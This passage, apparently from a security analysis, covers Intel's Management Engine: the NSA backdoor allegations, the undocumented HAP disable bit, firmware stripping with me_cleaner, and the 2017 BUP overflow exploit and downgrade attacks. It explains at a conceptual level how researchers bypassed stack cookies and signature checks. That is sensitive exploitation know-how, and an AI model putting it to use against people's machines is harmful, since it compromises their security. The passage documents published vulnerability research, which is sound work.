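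Intel has said less about whether it would sell chips without the engine. The laptop maker Purism had asked for such a chip, and in May 2017 Tom's Hardware's *Intel AMT Vulnerability Shows Intel’s Management Engine Can Be Dangerous* reported that Intel had not yet replied to the site's question about it. The article suggested that Intel might be unwilling to give up features it considers mandatory, such as copy protection.

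### Is there evidence of a backdoor?

Skochinsky and Corna addressed the popular belief that Intel built the ME for the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Skochinsky called "pretty unlikely". The engine has an ordinary history. The industry had been developing remote management for PCs since the mid-1990s, and Intel announced AMT in 2004 and put the first ME in a network controller in 2005. Intel later used the engine for other functions, such as fan control and a TPM, which made sense because they benefited from a processor separate from the operating system and the ME already provided one.

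This history explains why the ME exists without assuming that it was built for spying. It also explains why the ME has such extensive access to the computer, which is the main basis for Libreboot's charge. A tool that can reinstall the operating system over the network on a machine that won't boot needs powers that would also be useful to a spy, so those powers are not evidence that Intel intended the ME for spying. The history does not rule out later misuse.

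Skochinsky and Corna's other argument is about the HAP bit, an undocumented setting that Intel added for a US government programme and that halts most of the ME. They asked why the government would want the engine switched off if it controlled Intel. The HAP bit shows that part of the US government preferred to do without most of the engine, but it does not show why. An agency that had a backdoor in the ME would want to close it on its own computers, and an agency that had none would want the same switch if it feared bugs, as EFF did.

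On 16 October 2024 the Cyber Security Association of China accused Intel of putting a backdoor in almost all its processors since 2008 for the benefit of the NSA, as Law (2024) reported in *Chinese Trade Body Accuses Intel Of Intentionally Backdooring Its Products*. Jessica Lyons of The Register quoted the association as saying that this created an environment in which only the NSA was protected and everyone else was "naked", which seems to refer to the HAP bit. The association also accused Intel of using remote management as a cover for surveillance, according to TrendForce's *China Cyberspace Security Association Urges Probe into Intel’s Security Flaws* (2024), and complained about vulnerabilities and unreliable processors.

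The association is formally an industry group, but China's internet regulator supervises it, as Chelsea Sun reported for TMTPost. Its request for a security review of Intel's products was a serious threat because Intel earned more than a quarter of its revenue in China. After a similar review the year before, the regulator had barred operators of key infrastructure from buying the US company Micron's products (CNN, 2024).

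The accusation came during a dispute over US limits on China's access to chipmaking equipment, so the association had a political reason to make it. It could still be true, but CNN mentions no backdoor code or intercepted data offered as evidence. The association relied on facts about the ME that had been public for years and fit an innocent explanation equally well.

Intel answered the next day that it obeys local law, puts product safety and quality first, and would talk to the authorities to clear up any doubts. The statement quoted in Pandaily's *Intel Responds to Accusations of “Cybersecurity Threat” Warned by Chinese Authorities* does not mention the ME, the NSA or backdoors. The response was much milder than Intel's earlier denials, but with so much revenue at stake, Intel may simply have wanted to avoid a public argument with Beijing. Chinese authorities have since questioned Nvidia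 about backdoors in its AI chips.

The AMT flaw supports EFF's claim that the ME is a hazard, but the public evidence does not support the claim that Intel installed a backdoor. A writer for The New Oil, who disclaims any expertise, searched for several hours and found no case of attackers compromising the ME in its default state. This is weak reassurance, because such a search would miss the attacks Rutkowska gives as examples. Intel's secrecy harms the company as well as its customers. If Intel installed no backdoor, it cannot prove this while the code and the boot ROM remain closed, and a foreign government can repeat the charge whenever it is useful.

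### What Intel has done about the demands

By 2026, Intel had partly met EFF's first demand and had met none of the others. Its engineers described the ME's design in a conference talk in 2019 and in the much fuller paper of 2022, so owners can now learn from Intel how the ME starts and what protects it. Neither the talk nor the paper provides the list of modules and interfaces for each version that EFF asked for.

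Intel has not given customers a way to audit the firmware. Outsiders can read much of it, but only through their own work. Intel also does not offer a minimal image that can be audited, and Libreboot still says that only Intel can replace the firmware.

Owners also still have no official, documented way to disable the ME. When Portnoy and Eckersley asked for one, Intel had already built the HAP bit into the engine, and researchers disclosed the bit less than four months later.

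## The undocumented switch that stops most of the engine

On 28 August 2017, researchers at Positive Technologies revealed that Intel had built a switch into the ME that halts most of the engine soon after start-up. Intel had never told owners about the switch. Until then, people who wanted to get rid of the engine had tried deleting its firmware, with mixed results.

### Deleting the firmware

Up to ME version 5, an owner could erase all of the ME firmware and keep using the PC after changing a couple of bits in the flash descriptor, a block of hardware settings on the flash chip. From version 6, introduced with the Nehalem processors, a PC without valid ME firmware shut down after about 30 minutes. Corna suggests in *me_cleaner* that Intel did this to enforce its anti-theft service. That is plausible, because otherwise a thief could have erased the firmware to escape the lock.

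The half hour also gave owners time to write good firmware back to the chip after a failed update. But newer PCs don't start at all without ME firmware, according to the documentation for Dasharo, a coreboot-based firmware distribution from the company 3mdeb.

In 2016, Trammell Hudson erased the first page of the ME's region on his ThinkPad's flash chip and found that the laptop kept running past the 30-minute limit. Hackaday reported that Nicola Corna and Frederico Amedeo Izzo then wrote a script based on his finding. The script, me_cleaner, removes as much of the firmware as it can while still letting the computer start.

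The script works because Intel's signatures stop an owner from adding or changing code in the ME, but not from removing it. The firmware consists of about a dozen partitions, and Intel signs each one separately. The table that lists the partitions has only a checksum, which anyone can recalculate, so an owner can remove whole partitions without breaking a signature. Inside the one partition that has to stay, the engine first checks the modules it needs and looks for the others later.

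Purism's *Neutralizing Intel Management Engine on Librem laptops* describes an ME 10 machine from which the company's engineer had removed 21 of the engine's 23 modules, including the kernel and the network stack. These made up more than 92 per cent of the code. BUP, the module that initialises the platform, turns off the 30-minute timer as part of its normal work, then finds no other modules to start, and the engine stops. After the removal, the graphics driver kept crashing on one of the engineer's two test installations, though his colleagues could not reproduce the fault.

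Corna gives these results for the script:

| ME version | Modules left | Original size | Reduced size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and earlier | None | Not given | Nothing left |
| 6 to 10 | ROMP (a small loader) and BUP | 1.5 MB, or 5 MB with AMT | About 90 KB |
| 11 | RBE, kernel, SYSLIB and BUP | 2 MB, or 7 MB with AMT | About 300 KB |

In an August 2017 article, researchers at Positive Technologies put the minimum size for ME 11 at 650 KB. The difference is mostly due to timing. Corna did not yet fully understand the new firmware format and could remove only about half of the code. He improved the script soon after the company released its unpacking tool.

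Even 300 KB is more than three times what remained on the older versions, but some of the apparent growth is code that used to run from the boot ROM, where nobody could count it. Purism explains that Intel had moved most of the ROM's code to the flash chip.

The ME 11 version of the script also depended on an accident, which Positive Technologies' researchers worked out while testing it. Deleting the ME's file system prevents BUP from reading one of its configuration files. A flag that the file should set then keeps its default value of zero, which makes BUP disable the engine temporarily. Intel's server firmware always sets this flag to one, and its firmware for low-power mobile chips ignores it, so the method fails on both.

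### How the researchers found the switch

Dmitry Sklyarov, Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of Positive Technologies found a cleaner method while studying ME 11. They had recovered the tables needed to decompress its modules, so they could read BUP's code, but their first clue came from software that Intel gives motherboard manufacturers to configure the engine. Intel does not supply this software to the public, but copies circulate online.

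The tools contain files that describe the chipset's settings. One field was named "reserve_hap" and had the comment "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable". The researchers linked the phrase to an NSA programme through a web search, then turned the setting on to see what would happen. Intel's diagnostic utility reported that the ME was in "Alt Disable Mode", and the engine stopped responding to commands from the operating system. They looked at BUP again, which sets that status, to find out why.

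The setting is a single bit in the flash descriptor, outside the signed firmware. Changing it therefore leaves Intel's signatures valid, and the engine accepts the change as legitimate. The researchers also noted that many motherboards have the wrong access rights on their flash chips. On those boards, software running on the PC can change the descriptor, so malware as well as the owner could change the setting.

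### What the HAP bit does

BUP runs in five stages. In the first, it determines which mode the engine should run in. In the next three, it initialises the platform as usual, even if the HAP bit is set. In the fifth, it normally starts the rest of the engine's modules. In HAP mode, it instead enters a loop, which it leaves only when the power-management controller reports an event such as a restart or shutdown.

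AMT never starts in this mode, so an intruder could not use the login flaw of May 2017. The firmware TPM and protected video do not start either.

Ermolov and Goryachy give three reasons for believing that the engine stops. They had read the code that puts BUP into the loop. They had also removed modules that the ME normally needs, and the engine did not crash with the bit set, which suggests that it never tried to load them. Finally, they found no code in the RBE, the kernel or SYSLIB that could take the engine out of the mode. They had to rely on the apparent copy in pre-release firmware for the boot ROM. This leaves a small gap in the argument, since none of the ROM functions they had seen would involve restarting a halted engine.

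### Why "disabled" overstates it

Five pieces of Intel's code still run every time the computer starts:

- the boot ROM
- the RBE, the loader that checks the modules needed first
- the kernel
- SYSLIB, the system library
- BUP, which does most of the work before the engine halts.

Purism lists 43 modules in a normal ME 11 image. The four on the flash chip make up about 14 per cent of the code by size, and BUP alone is half of that. But all four run before the loop, with the access they need to initialise the whole machine. Ermolov and Goryachy say that the HAP bit protects against flaws in every module except these and the boot ROM. It therefore did not protect against the flaw in BUP that the same researchers used later that year to run unsigned code.

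Timothy Pearson of Raptor Engineering objected on the coreboot mailing list in December 2017 that the ME was "limited but NOT disabled". He thought the same of AMD's equivalent. In his view, the remaining code could still be attacked, and neither coprocessor could ever be removed from its system.

His wording is more accurate than that of most sellers. A processor running in a loop is still powered and connected to the rest of the machine. The absence of running network software matters a great deal, because a remote attacker can no longer send the processor a malicious packet. However, an attacker who can write to the flash chip can still try to feed bad data to the code that runs first.

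When HAP mode is on, BUP also sets an additional bit in the policy for Boot Guard, the feature that checks the BIOS at start-up. Ermolov and Goryachy could not find out what this bit controls, and Corna (2018), in *HAP AltMeDisable bit*, still described its effect as unknown the following January. It might make the check stricter to compensate for the halted engine, or relax a check that the halted engine can no longer support. An owner who sets the HAP bit therefore avoids many known risks but also changes Boot Guard without knowing what the change does.

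The HAP bit stops most of the Management Engine but leaves the computer working, and it takes effect only when someone changes the contents of the machine's own flash chip. The press nevertheless called it a kill switch, a term that suggests something more drastic and more remote, as in The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch*.

### Intel's confirmation

Positive Technologies showed its findings to Intel before publishing, and Intel allowed the firm to print its reply. Intel said it had made the modifications for equipment manufacturers, whose customer was evaluating the US government's High Assurance Platform programme. It added that the modifications had gone through a "limited validation cycle" and were "not an officially supported configuration". The Register asked Intel separately and received the same statement.

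Intel thus confirmed the link to the programme, but it did not name the manufacturers or the customer, or say why the customer objected to the engine. It also did not say whether, after the evaluation, any agency used computers with the bit set.

The switch seems to have had a predecessor, AltMeDisable, which Igor Skochinsky found on versions before ME 11. Corna says that it has essentially the same effect. But the first release of ME 11 apparently had no working HAP bit. When Purism's engineer tried the bit on version 11.0.0.1180, which his company's laptops had shipped with, the power light blinked slowly until he took out the battery. The bit worked on a later version, 11.0.18.1002, and he concluded that Intel had added it in between. If so, Intel deliberately carried the option over to the redesigned engine, which makes it unlikely that the option was a forgotten experiment.

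### What is known about the NSA's part

The NSA publicly acknowledged running the High Assurance Platform programme. Its *Using Trusted Computing Technologies to Provide Security in a Connected World* calls the programme "an NSA initiative" to define a framework for secure computers built from commercial parts. An earlier NSA page names the agency as the programme's manager.

The aim was to let people reach several separate networks from one workstation and move data safely between them. At the time, these users generally needed a separate computer for each network. *High Assurance Platform (HAP)* (Dobry, 2009), a presentation from the NSA's Commercial Solutions Center, lists among the goals doing work from unclassified to top secret on the same platform. Ermolov and Goryachy found this presentation when they searched for the meaning of the field.

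No public document shows that the NSA asked Intel for the bit. Ermolov and Goryachy wrote that they believed it met a typical requirement of government agencies, which want to reduce the risk of data leaking through side channels. Threatpost paraphrased them more strongly, saying they believed Intel had added the bit at the NSA's request because the agency saw the ME as a weak point. The same article wrongly credits me_cleaner to Positive Technologies, so its paraphrase may be unreliable too.

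The inference is still reasonable. A workstation that holds both secret and public data depends on software to keep them apart, and the ME runs below that software and can access both. Anyone designing such a workstation would want to limit what the ME does, even if they knew of no flaw in it.

The customer need not have been the NSA. Dark Reading's *NSA Winds Down Secure Virtualization Platform Development* reported that the agency was ending new development of the framework after two releases, and that companies had commercialised it and other parts of the government had adopted it. Another agency or a contractor could have been evaluating a product based on the programme. Dasharo's documentation concludes from the bit that "not even the US government trusts ME entirely". That is probably true of some people in the government, but it goes further than Intel's statement.

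### Computers sold with the engine halted

Purism quickly used the discovery, announcing on 19 October 2017 that its Librem laptops were available with the ME "completely and verifiably disabled". Owners of recent models could get the change as an update. Purism (2017) also said that removing the engine entirely was the next step, so "completely" overstated the change. Its engineer was more careful in his technical account and made an exception for exploits in the earliest part of the engine's start-up.

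"Verifiably" also needs some qualification. The company's evidence was two coreboot error messages, which reported a bad partition table and a failure in BUP. According to the engineer, an engine halted by the HAP bit gives coreboot no status, and coreboot misreports this as corrupted firmware. A missing status is expected from a halted engine, but it does not prove that the engine has halted. The researchers' analysis of BUP's code is better evidence.

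Purism's preparations show how much of an ordinary laptop depends on the engine. When the engineer first ran me_cleaner on the newer Librems, the Wi-Fi card worked only some of the time. The ME controls the clocks, and without the right configuration it never switched on the one the card needs. Restoring the ME's file system fixed the Wi-Fi, but then the laptop would not power off and had trouble restarting. The restoration may have undone the accidental disable mode the researchers had found, though the engineer did not establish this. In the end he used newer firmware, copied the old configuration settings into it and set the HAP bit.

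Purism combines the bit with me_cleaner, so that if Intel's switch fails, the engine has nothing left to load. Purism's *Intel’s Management Engine* explains that the company can do this because it decides how to set the permanent fuses on its machines. It leaves unset the fuses that would require the full firmware to be present or prevent coreboot from running. Buyers of other brands have no say, because the manufacturer has usually made the choice before the computer leaves the factory.

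System76, an American seller of Linux computers, announced its own plan for the ME after Intel disclosed a group of flaws in it on 20 November 2017. Neowin's *Linux hardware vendor outlines Intel Management Engine firmware plan* reported that the company would disable the engine on laptops with sixth- to eighth-generation processors but leave it on in desktops. The System76 engineer in charge, posting as jackpot51, said he would use both the HAP bit and code removal wherever possible. SecurityWeek reported that Carl Richell, the company's chief executive, asked Intel to keep the ability to disable the ME. Intel had never promised to keep the HAP bit.

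Dell had been selling such machines for much longer. In December 2017, buyers noticed an option on its website labelled "Intel vPro – ME inoperable, custom order". Dell told PC Perspective (2017) that for a number of years it had disabled the engine in the factory on certain business computers, at some customers' request. It said it had not sold the option to the general public because the option could also disable other functions, and that it had put the option online by mistake. HEXUS's *Dell now offers PCs Intel Management Engine disabled* reported the option on several Latitude laptops, including the Rugged models, for $17 to $30.

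Dell's statement mentions only "commercial customers", though people often describe its offer as a government option. The term could include government contractors and perhaps agencies, but it would also cover an ordinary company with a large order. Dell did not say which method it used, but Dasharo's documentation gives Dell's laptops as an example of soft-disabling, a different method from the HAP bit.

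### What a buyer can get in 2026

The difference between soft-disabling the ME and setting the HAP bit has become important for buyers. In a soft disable, the BIOS sends the ME a stop message over HECI, and the engine stays off until another message turns it on. Dasharo's documentation says that a "Disable ME" option in a BIOS menu usually does this. A soft disable is easier to undo than the HAP bit, and the full firmware has to remain on the flash chip, so all of its features can start again.

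System76 still offers laptops with the engine off. The company's *What is the Intel Management Engine?* says that machines with its open firmware typically have the engine disabled by default, except where this would break something such as suspend and resume. Owners can turn it on or off with a configuration tool. On models with proprietary firmware, the BIOS menu may include the option, but on some of them the engine has come back on after a firmware update and owners have had to disable it again.

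The arrangement has needed regular repair. In June 2023, Slashdot's *System76's Open Firmware 'Re-Disables' Intel's Management Engine* reported that System76 had fixed a coreboot bug that kept it from disabling the engine. The fix covered its newest laptops and most older ones, but not those with Tiger Lake processors, which had a fault in the silicon.

Deleting the firmware is no longer much of an alternative. In *ME_Cleaner and new CPUs*, a discussion on Purism's forum about the Librem 14, one participant pointed out that nobody had updated me_cleaner's code since October 2018. Another said that there was no way to strip firmware newer than ME 11, and that the location of the HAP bit varied between chipsets. The Librem 14 therefore relied on the bit alone. 3mdeb advises against stripping even the older firmware on production machines without extensive testing, because it can upset power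 management.

This has left owners more dependent on Intel than they were in 2017. Hudson and Corna's method didn't need Intel's approval, but it stopped working when the firmware changed. The remaining methods all use a mode that Intel built and could remove from a future version.

### Was it fair to keep the switch from everyone else?

Critics could fairly complain that Intel gave one government's suppliers an exemption it denied to ordinary owners. In May 2017, EFF had asked for a supported way to disable the ME, and Purism had asked for chips without it. Intel already had something close to what EFF wanted but had not disclosed it. Ordinary owners, who had the least power to negotiate, had to experiment on their own laptops with a script and leaked tools.

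Intel gave limited testing as its reason for not supporting the mode. Independent sellers later had problems that support this reason. Purism lost Wi-Fi on its laptops, System76 has had to leave the engine on in some models, and 3mdeb warns about power management. Some of these problems come from deleting code, not from setting the HAP bit, which 3mdeb considers the gentler method. Still, Intel ships chipsets to every large PC manufacturer, so it would have had to test the bit on thousands of hardware combinations before promising that it worked.

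That justifies not guaranteeing the mode, but it doesn't justify hiding it. Intel could have documented the mode and warned owners that they would use it at their own risk. It could also have tested the mode more fully once it knew that people wanted it. Dell's custom orders weaken the excuse further, since Dell had for years considered a disabled engine good enough to sell to selected customers, even if it used another method.

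Keeping the bit secret also did little to stop malware from using it once copies of the manufacturers' tools were on the internet. Correct access rights on the flash chip would have protected owners better.

The unequal treatment is therefore real, but Dell's case suggests it favoured large customers in general, not only the state. A governance coprocessor would make the problem worse, because a government that required one on AI chips might want to exempt its own military.

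## Running unsigned code inside the engine, November 2017

On 20 November 2017, Intel disclosed that attackers could run their own code inside the ME despite the signature check. Its advisory, INTEL-SA-00086, covered eight flaws, and Intel (2017) rated the most serious 8.2 out of 10. Intel credited the discovery to Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy, two of the Positive Technologies researchers who had disclosed the HAP bit in August. They explained the flaw on 6 December at the Black Hat Europe security conference, in a paper called *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer, or Running Unsigned Code*.

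The score was lower than the AMT login flaw's 9.8 because an attacker needed more access to begin with. But the new flaw gave control of the engine itself, while an AMT login gave only the powers of a company technician. By the researchers' count, only one earlier public flaw, the one behind the 2009 rootkit, had let anyone run arbitrary code in the ME.

### The search for an unsigned input

Intel signs almost everything the ME reads, so Ermolov and Goryachy looked for exceptions. They considered replacing the flash chip with a device that would supply genuine firmware for the signature check and altered firmware when the ME read the same data again. This would have failed because the ME reads the data before checking it and compares any later reading with the first. They also found mistakes in the code that processes signed data, but only someone with Intel's private key could have exploited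 them.

The ME's file system, also on the flash chip, looked more promising because many privileged programs keep their settings there. According to their conference slides, Ermolov and Goryachy chose to study one of these programs, BUP, because it is present on every platform, processes a large amount of configuration data, has access to sensitive hardware and can start other programs.

That last permission was especially valuable because in ME 11 a program that could start other programs could give them more privileges than it had.

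### How the attack got past Intel's protections

At start-up, BUP reads a file of settings for the Trace Hub, a debugging device in the chipset. Intel had not signed this file. BUP reserved 808 bytes of memory for the contents but copied in the whole file, however long it was. A longer file would overwrite whatever came next in memory, which is called a buffer overflow.

The overflow happened on the stack, where a program keeps temporary data. The stack also holds return addresses, which are the locations where the program continues after it finishes a function. An attacker who can change a return address can divert the program to different code.

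Intel had protected the ME against this with a stack cookie, a random number placed between the temporary data and the return address. An overflow that reaches the return address also overwrites the cookie, so the program checks the cookie at the end of the function and stops if it has changed. Ermolov and Goryachy could not predict the number, and sabotaging the random number generator would not have helped, because the ME does not start without it.

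The exploit got around the cookie by taking control before BUP checked it. BUP copied the file in small blocks and used a pointer, or stored memory address, to find where each block should go. The pointer was at the far end of the same stack, so an overlong file could overwrite it, and BUP would then write the next block wherever the attacker chose. The attacker could use that block to change the return address of a function that was still running, so BUP would never reach the cookie check.

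To do this, an attacker has to know where things are in memory. Many operating systems put programs at random addresses to make this harder, but ME 11 did not, so an attacker could work out the addresses in advance by studying the firmware.

The remaining protection was that the ME would not execute anything on the stack as code. The researchers therefore ran short pieces of Intel's own code that were already in memory, in an order that made BUP start a new process with the highest privileges. This technique is called return-oriented programming. BUP normally checks the signatures of the modules it starts, but by then the researchers controlled BUP.

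The attack worked because BUP, which was genuine and validly signed, accepted an unsigned file without adequately checking it. It did not break Intel's signature scheme. The researchers suspected that Intel's programmers had copied BUP's file-reading code from another module that needed a more complicated method, so the badly placed pointer may have been unnecessary.

### What control of the engine gave the researchers

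Ermolov and Goryachy used the flaw to switch the chipset into a debugging state that Intel calls "Red" and describes in a white paper on a different flaw (Intel, 2020). Red lets Intel's engineers debug any device in the chipset, and entering it normally requires a token that Intel has signed for one particular chip. The ME is supposed to erase its secrets before the debugging interface opens.

The researchers reached Red without a token. They could then follow the ME's code as it ran, read the memory of its kernel and all its programs, and control about 50 internal devices that only the ME can fully access. The main processor can use very few of these devices. According to the announcement of *Inside Intel Management Engine*, a CCC talk later that month, the flaw also allowed debugging over USB when combined with another Intel interface.

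The researchers also copied the boot ROM, whose contents they could previously only infer from pre-release firmware. They completed the Huffman tables for ME 11, extracted two of the engine's platform keys, bypassed Boot Guard and turned on AMT on a computer sold without it. EFF had asked Intel in May for a way to audit the engine. Outsiders could now examine it much more closely, but only because the researchers had broken in.

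According to *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer*, the flaw could endanger Boot Guard, the firmware TPM, protected video and Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protects parts of a program from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. The danger to SGX may have been limited. Intel (2020) says in a white paper on a later hardware flaw in the ME that SGX relies on the engine only for a secure clock and counters, and only on client PCs.

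Matthew Garrett, who blogs as mjg59, explained what the flaw meant for disk encryption. A TPM releases the disk's key only if the computer has started with the expected software. It checks this using a series of hashes, the first of which the ME computes from the beginning of the BIOS. An attacker who controls the ME can send the TPM the expected hash even if the BIOS is different. The TPM then releases the key, and the attacker can read the disk.

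Remote attestation fails for the same reason. In remote attestation, a TPM signs a record of the hashes and sends it to a server, which decides whether to trust the computer. A company might use this to keep unpatched laptops away from confidential files. After an attack on the ME, the signature would still be valid but the record could be false.

Garrett thought the firmware TPM was even worse off because its private keys are inside the ME, where an attacker could copy them and then impersonate the computer from somewhere else. He concluded that the firmware TPM was essentially worthless to companies, since a company can't know whether someone copied the keys before it bought the machine.

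Garrett also pointed out that a skilled attacker could already open up a separate TPM chip and extract its keys. The ME flaw made such attacks quicker and easier. He advised companies and likely targets of skilled attackers to take the flaw seriously, but thought almost everyone else could ignore it.

### Who could carry out the attack

An attacker had to write the malicious settings file to the ME's region of the flash chip. Someone with physical access could do this with a flash programmer or, on some motherboards, by using a jumper that lifts the write protection.

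Software could also write to the ME's region if the computer's manufacturer had left it unprotected. Intel told customers that, without its recommended protection, an attacker needed only control of the operating system's kernel. Manufacturers were supposed to turn the protection on at the end of production, but Ermolov and Goryachy said many had not. Even on a correctly configured machine, a flaw in the BIOS could help an attacker, because the BIOS can send the ME a request to open the region for writing.

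Ermolov and Goryachy believed a remote attack was possible if all of these conditions held:

1. AMT was active on the target.
2. The attacker knew the AMT administrator's password or could bypass the login.
3. The BIOS had no password, or the attacker knew it.
4. The BIOS had a setting that opened the ME's region for writing.

The AMT login flaw of May 2017 could satisfy the second condition. If a company had provisioned AMT and never installed the fix, an intruder could log in with an empty answer and change the BIOS settings as a technician would. The unpatched machines described earlier still mattered in November because an intruder could combine two flaws that Intel had rated separately to get from the network into the engine.

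Intel's advisory says that exploiting the main flaw requires local or physical access. This is consistent with the researchers' account, because AMT gives a remote intruder much of the access that a person at the keyboard has. But the third and fourth conditions rule out many machines, and the researchers did not estimate how many met all four.

### Why the HAP bit did not help

With the HAP bit set, the ME halts only after BUP has initialised the platform. BUP reads the Trace Hub settings while doing so, and would therefore process the malicious file before it reached the instruction to halt. Ermolov and Goryachy told their audience that the HAP bit was "no cure-all" for the flaw they had found.

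Intel could not simply have made the bit take effect earlier, because a computer cannot start until BUP has done this work.

Removing firmware with me_cleaner did not help either, because the script has to leave BUP in place. An attacker who could write to the flash chip could restore any settings file the owner had deleted, and could usually clear the HAP bit too, since it is stored on the same chip.

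Setting the HAP bit still gave some protection against intruders on the network. AMT never starts when the bit is set, so the machine could not meet the first condition for a remote attack. The bit gave almost no protection against somebody using this flaw to tamper with an unattended laptop.

The researchers already knew this when they published the HAP bit on 28 August. They warned in their article that the bit gave no protection against flaws in BUP, and they had reported such a flaw to Intel two months before. Readers could easily have taken the warning as theoretical.

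Sellers of computers with the ME "disabled" now had a harder case to make. According to TechPowerUp's *Intel to Deploy Management Engine Lock to Prevent Disabling, Rollback* (2017), Purism's founder Todd Weaver told The Register after the Black Hat talk that there was no current Intel processor for people who did not want the ME at all. He noted that the flaw was in firmware Intel still required.

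### Which processors and flaws

The Black Hat paper lists sixth- to eighth-generation Core processors and various Xeon, Atom, Pentium and Celeron models as affected by INTEL-SA-00086, while the current advisory starts with the first Core generation. Both are right, because the advisory covers several flaws and Intel revised it after publication.

CCIRC's *Intel security update*, from the Canadian government's cyber incident centre, records that the advisory's original title named only version 11 of the ME. Intel updated the advisory's references to versions 8 to 10 on 29 November and to versions 6 and 7 in December. These older versions had two flaws in AMT but not the one in BUP. The table below lists the flaws as given in the final version of the advisory, from February 2018. SPS is Intel's server firmware, and TXE, the Trusted Execution Engine, is the corresponding firmware for low-power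 chips.

| Flaw | Affected firmware | What an attacker could do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2017-5705 | ME 11 | Run any code in the engine | 8.2 |
| CVE-2017-5706 | SPS 4.0 | Run any code in the engine | 8.2 |
| CVE-2017-5707 | TXE 3.0 | Run any code in the engine | 8.2 |
| CVE-2017-5708 | ME 11 | Reach privileged content | 7.5 |
| CVE-2017-5709 | SPS 4.0 | Reach privileged content | 7.5 |
| CVE-2017-5710 | TXE 3.0 | Reach privileged content | 7.5 |
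| CVE-2017-5711 | AMT in ME 6 to 11 | Run code with AMT's privileges, given local access | 6.7 |
| CVE-2017-5712 | AMT in ME 6 to 11 | Run code with AMT's privileges over the network, given an administrator's login | 7.2 |

Ermolov and Goryachy's discovery corresponds to the first three entries. Intel describes each as "multiple buffer overflows in kernel", although BUP is an ordinary process outside the ME's kernel. Intel also thanks the researchers for the "initial finding", so it probably found similar mistakes in its own review and grouped them together.

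A Core computer from the first five generations could therefore have one of the AMT flaws but not the BUP flaw, and Intel says consumer models from those generations had neither. Intel did not release a fix for business machines with ME 6 or 7 because it no longer supported those versions. Intel confirmed in a 2020 white paper that ME 12 and later do not have the BUP flaw.

### From the report to the advisory

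Positive Technologies reported the flaw to Intel on 27 June 2017, and Intel began investigating the next day. Intel asked for a demonstration on 5 July, received more information on 6 July and acknowledged the flaw on 17 July. The researchers received a bounty on 28 July. Intel published the advisory on 20 November, 146 days after the report.

By comparison, Intel had disclosed the AMT login flaw 59 days after Embedi reported it. Intel took longer this time partly because the report led it to conduct a wider review of the ME, the server firmware and TXE. It also had to prepare updates for all three and get them to computer manufacturers. Positive Technologies (2017) thanked Intel for its cooperation and said the delay had given Intel time to find the best fix and tell its partners. The researchers withheld the technical details until 16 days after the advisory.

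Intel published a tool that checks whether a computer is vulnerable, but owners again had to get the update from the computer's manufacturer. Intel says it cannot offer one update for everyone because manufacturers customise the ME firmware. Intel last reviewed its support page for the flaws in May 2026, more than eight years after the advisory.

### Why the update did not settle the matter

The update corrected the mistake in BUP, but an attacker could undo the correction with a downgrade attack, replacing the updated firmware with an older version and adding the malicious settings file. This was possible because the boot ROM in these chipsets checked that firmware carried Intel's signature but not how old it was.

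The attacker would need write access to the ME's region of the flash chip, but the original attack needed that too, so almost anyone who could exploit the flaw could also undo the fix. Garrett called the update "pretty pointless" for this reason, and thought that people whose security depended on the ME would probably have to buy new hardware.

The version check that Embedi had met when it tried a downgrade applied only to normal updates, so it could not stop someone from writing directly to the flash chip. Even for normal updates, it was not entirely reliable. On 5 September 2017, Intel (2017) admitted in another advisory, INTEL-SA-00082, that two repaired versions from the 11.0 series would accept certain 11.6 versions that still had the AMT login flaw. A local administrator could make a computer vulnerable again by installing what looked like an upgrade.

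Ermolov and Goryachy checked version 11.8.50.3399, the minimum version Intel recommended for most affected PCs, and found that the update had also left the exposed pointer on the stack. Their overlong file no longer worked against that version, but someone who found another overflow might have been able to use the same trick. Intel has since strengthened the stack cookie by combining it with the return address, according to Gehler and colleagues.

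Intel had more success replacing keys that an attacker might have stolen. When the ME starts, the boot ROM uses the firmware's security version number to calculate some of the engine's keys, so firmware with a higher number gets different keys. Positive Technologies later explained that a flaw in the updatable firmware exposes only these derived keys, not the root keys they come from. After INTEL-SA-00086, Intel could also issue new private keys for proving to a server that an engine was genuine. Intel's servers gave these keys only to firmware with the higher number.

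To get the new keys, owners had to update a Windows licensing program as well as the firmware, but Intel did not make this clear until the end of January 2018. Intel added a recovery tool for Linux a week later. The new keys mainly protected companies that communicated with the engine over the internet. They did not stop an attacker from running code on a downgraded laptop or bypassing its Boot Guard check.

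### How Intel later dealt with downgrades

In February 2020, Intel (2019) added a note to its support page for a later group of flaws, describing downgrades as a "known issue" in every version of the ME through 11. The company called downgrading a physical attack and advised owners to keep their computers in their possession. This advice was sensible for most people, but it understated the risk for owners whose manufacturers had not protected the flash chip. Intel had said in 2017 that an attacker who controlled the operating system could install a malicious firmware image on those machines.

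Intel's permanent fix was to record the lowest acceptable security version number in fuses on the chip. Once that number increases, the ME rejects older firmware even if an attacker writes it directly to the flash chip. Intel calls this hardware anti-rollback.

The chipsets for Skylake and Kaby Lake processors, which run ME 11, do not support this protection against firmware downgrades. The low-power Apollo Lake chips, which also had the flaw in BUP, support it only if the manufacturer turned it on during production and the BIOS supports it. From ME 12, PCs no longer need the manufacturer to turn it on, but they still need a suitable BIOS. Intel conceded in its June 2020 white paper that, on machines without this protection, its latest firmware could not prevent a physical downgrade to versions affected by INTEL-SA-00086.

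Sellers such as System76 still turn the ME off on later processors, although TechPowerUp's headline described the new mechanism as a lock against disabling the engine as well as against downgrades. But if a new firmware version causes problems and has raised the number in the fuses, the owner cannot go back to the previous version and has to wait for Intel and the manufacturer to release another.

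## Use by attackers and later flaws

In June 2017, the month after Intel announced the AMT login flaw, Microsoft reported that a hacking group had used AMT to transfer files inside networks it had already broken into. The group, which Microsoft calls PLATINUM, used a remote-management feature that worked as Intel had designed it, so the group did not need the login flaw or any other flaw in AMT.

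### PLATINUM's hidden channel

Microsoft first described PLATINUM in April 2016 as a well-resourced group with targets in South and Southeast Asia. Axios' *Notorious Platinum hacker group resurfaces* (2019) says that the group is believed to be sponsored by a government, and that it had used its malware for at least seven years before anyone noticed.

The feature PLATINUM used, Serial-over-LAN (SOL), gives a computer a virtual serial port, which is a simple connection for sending text and data, and links that port to the network through the ME. Kaplan, Sellmer and Lelli (2017), of Microsoft's Windows Defender research team, explain that SOL relies on the ME's own network software. SOL therefore works even if someone has turned off networking in Windows, as long as the computer is physically connected.

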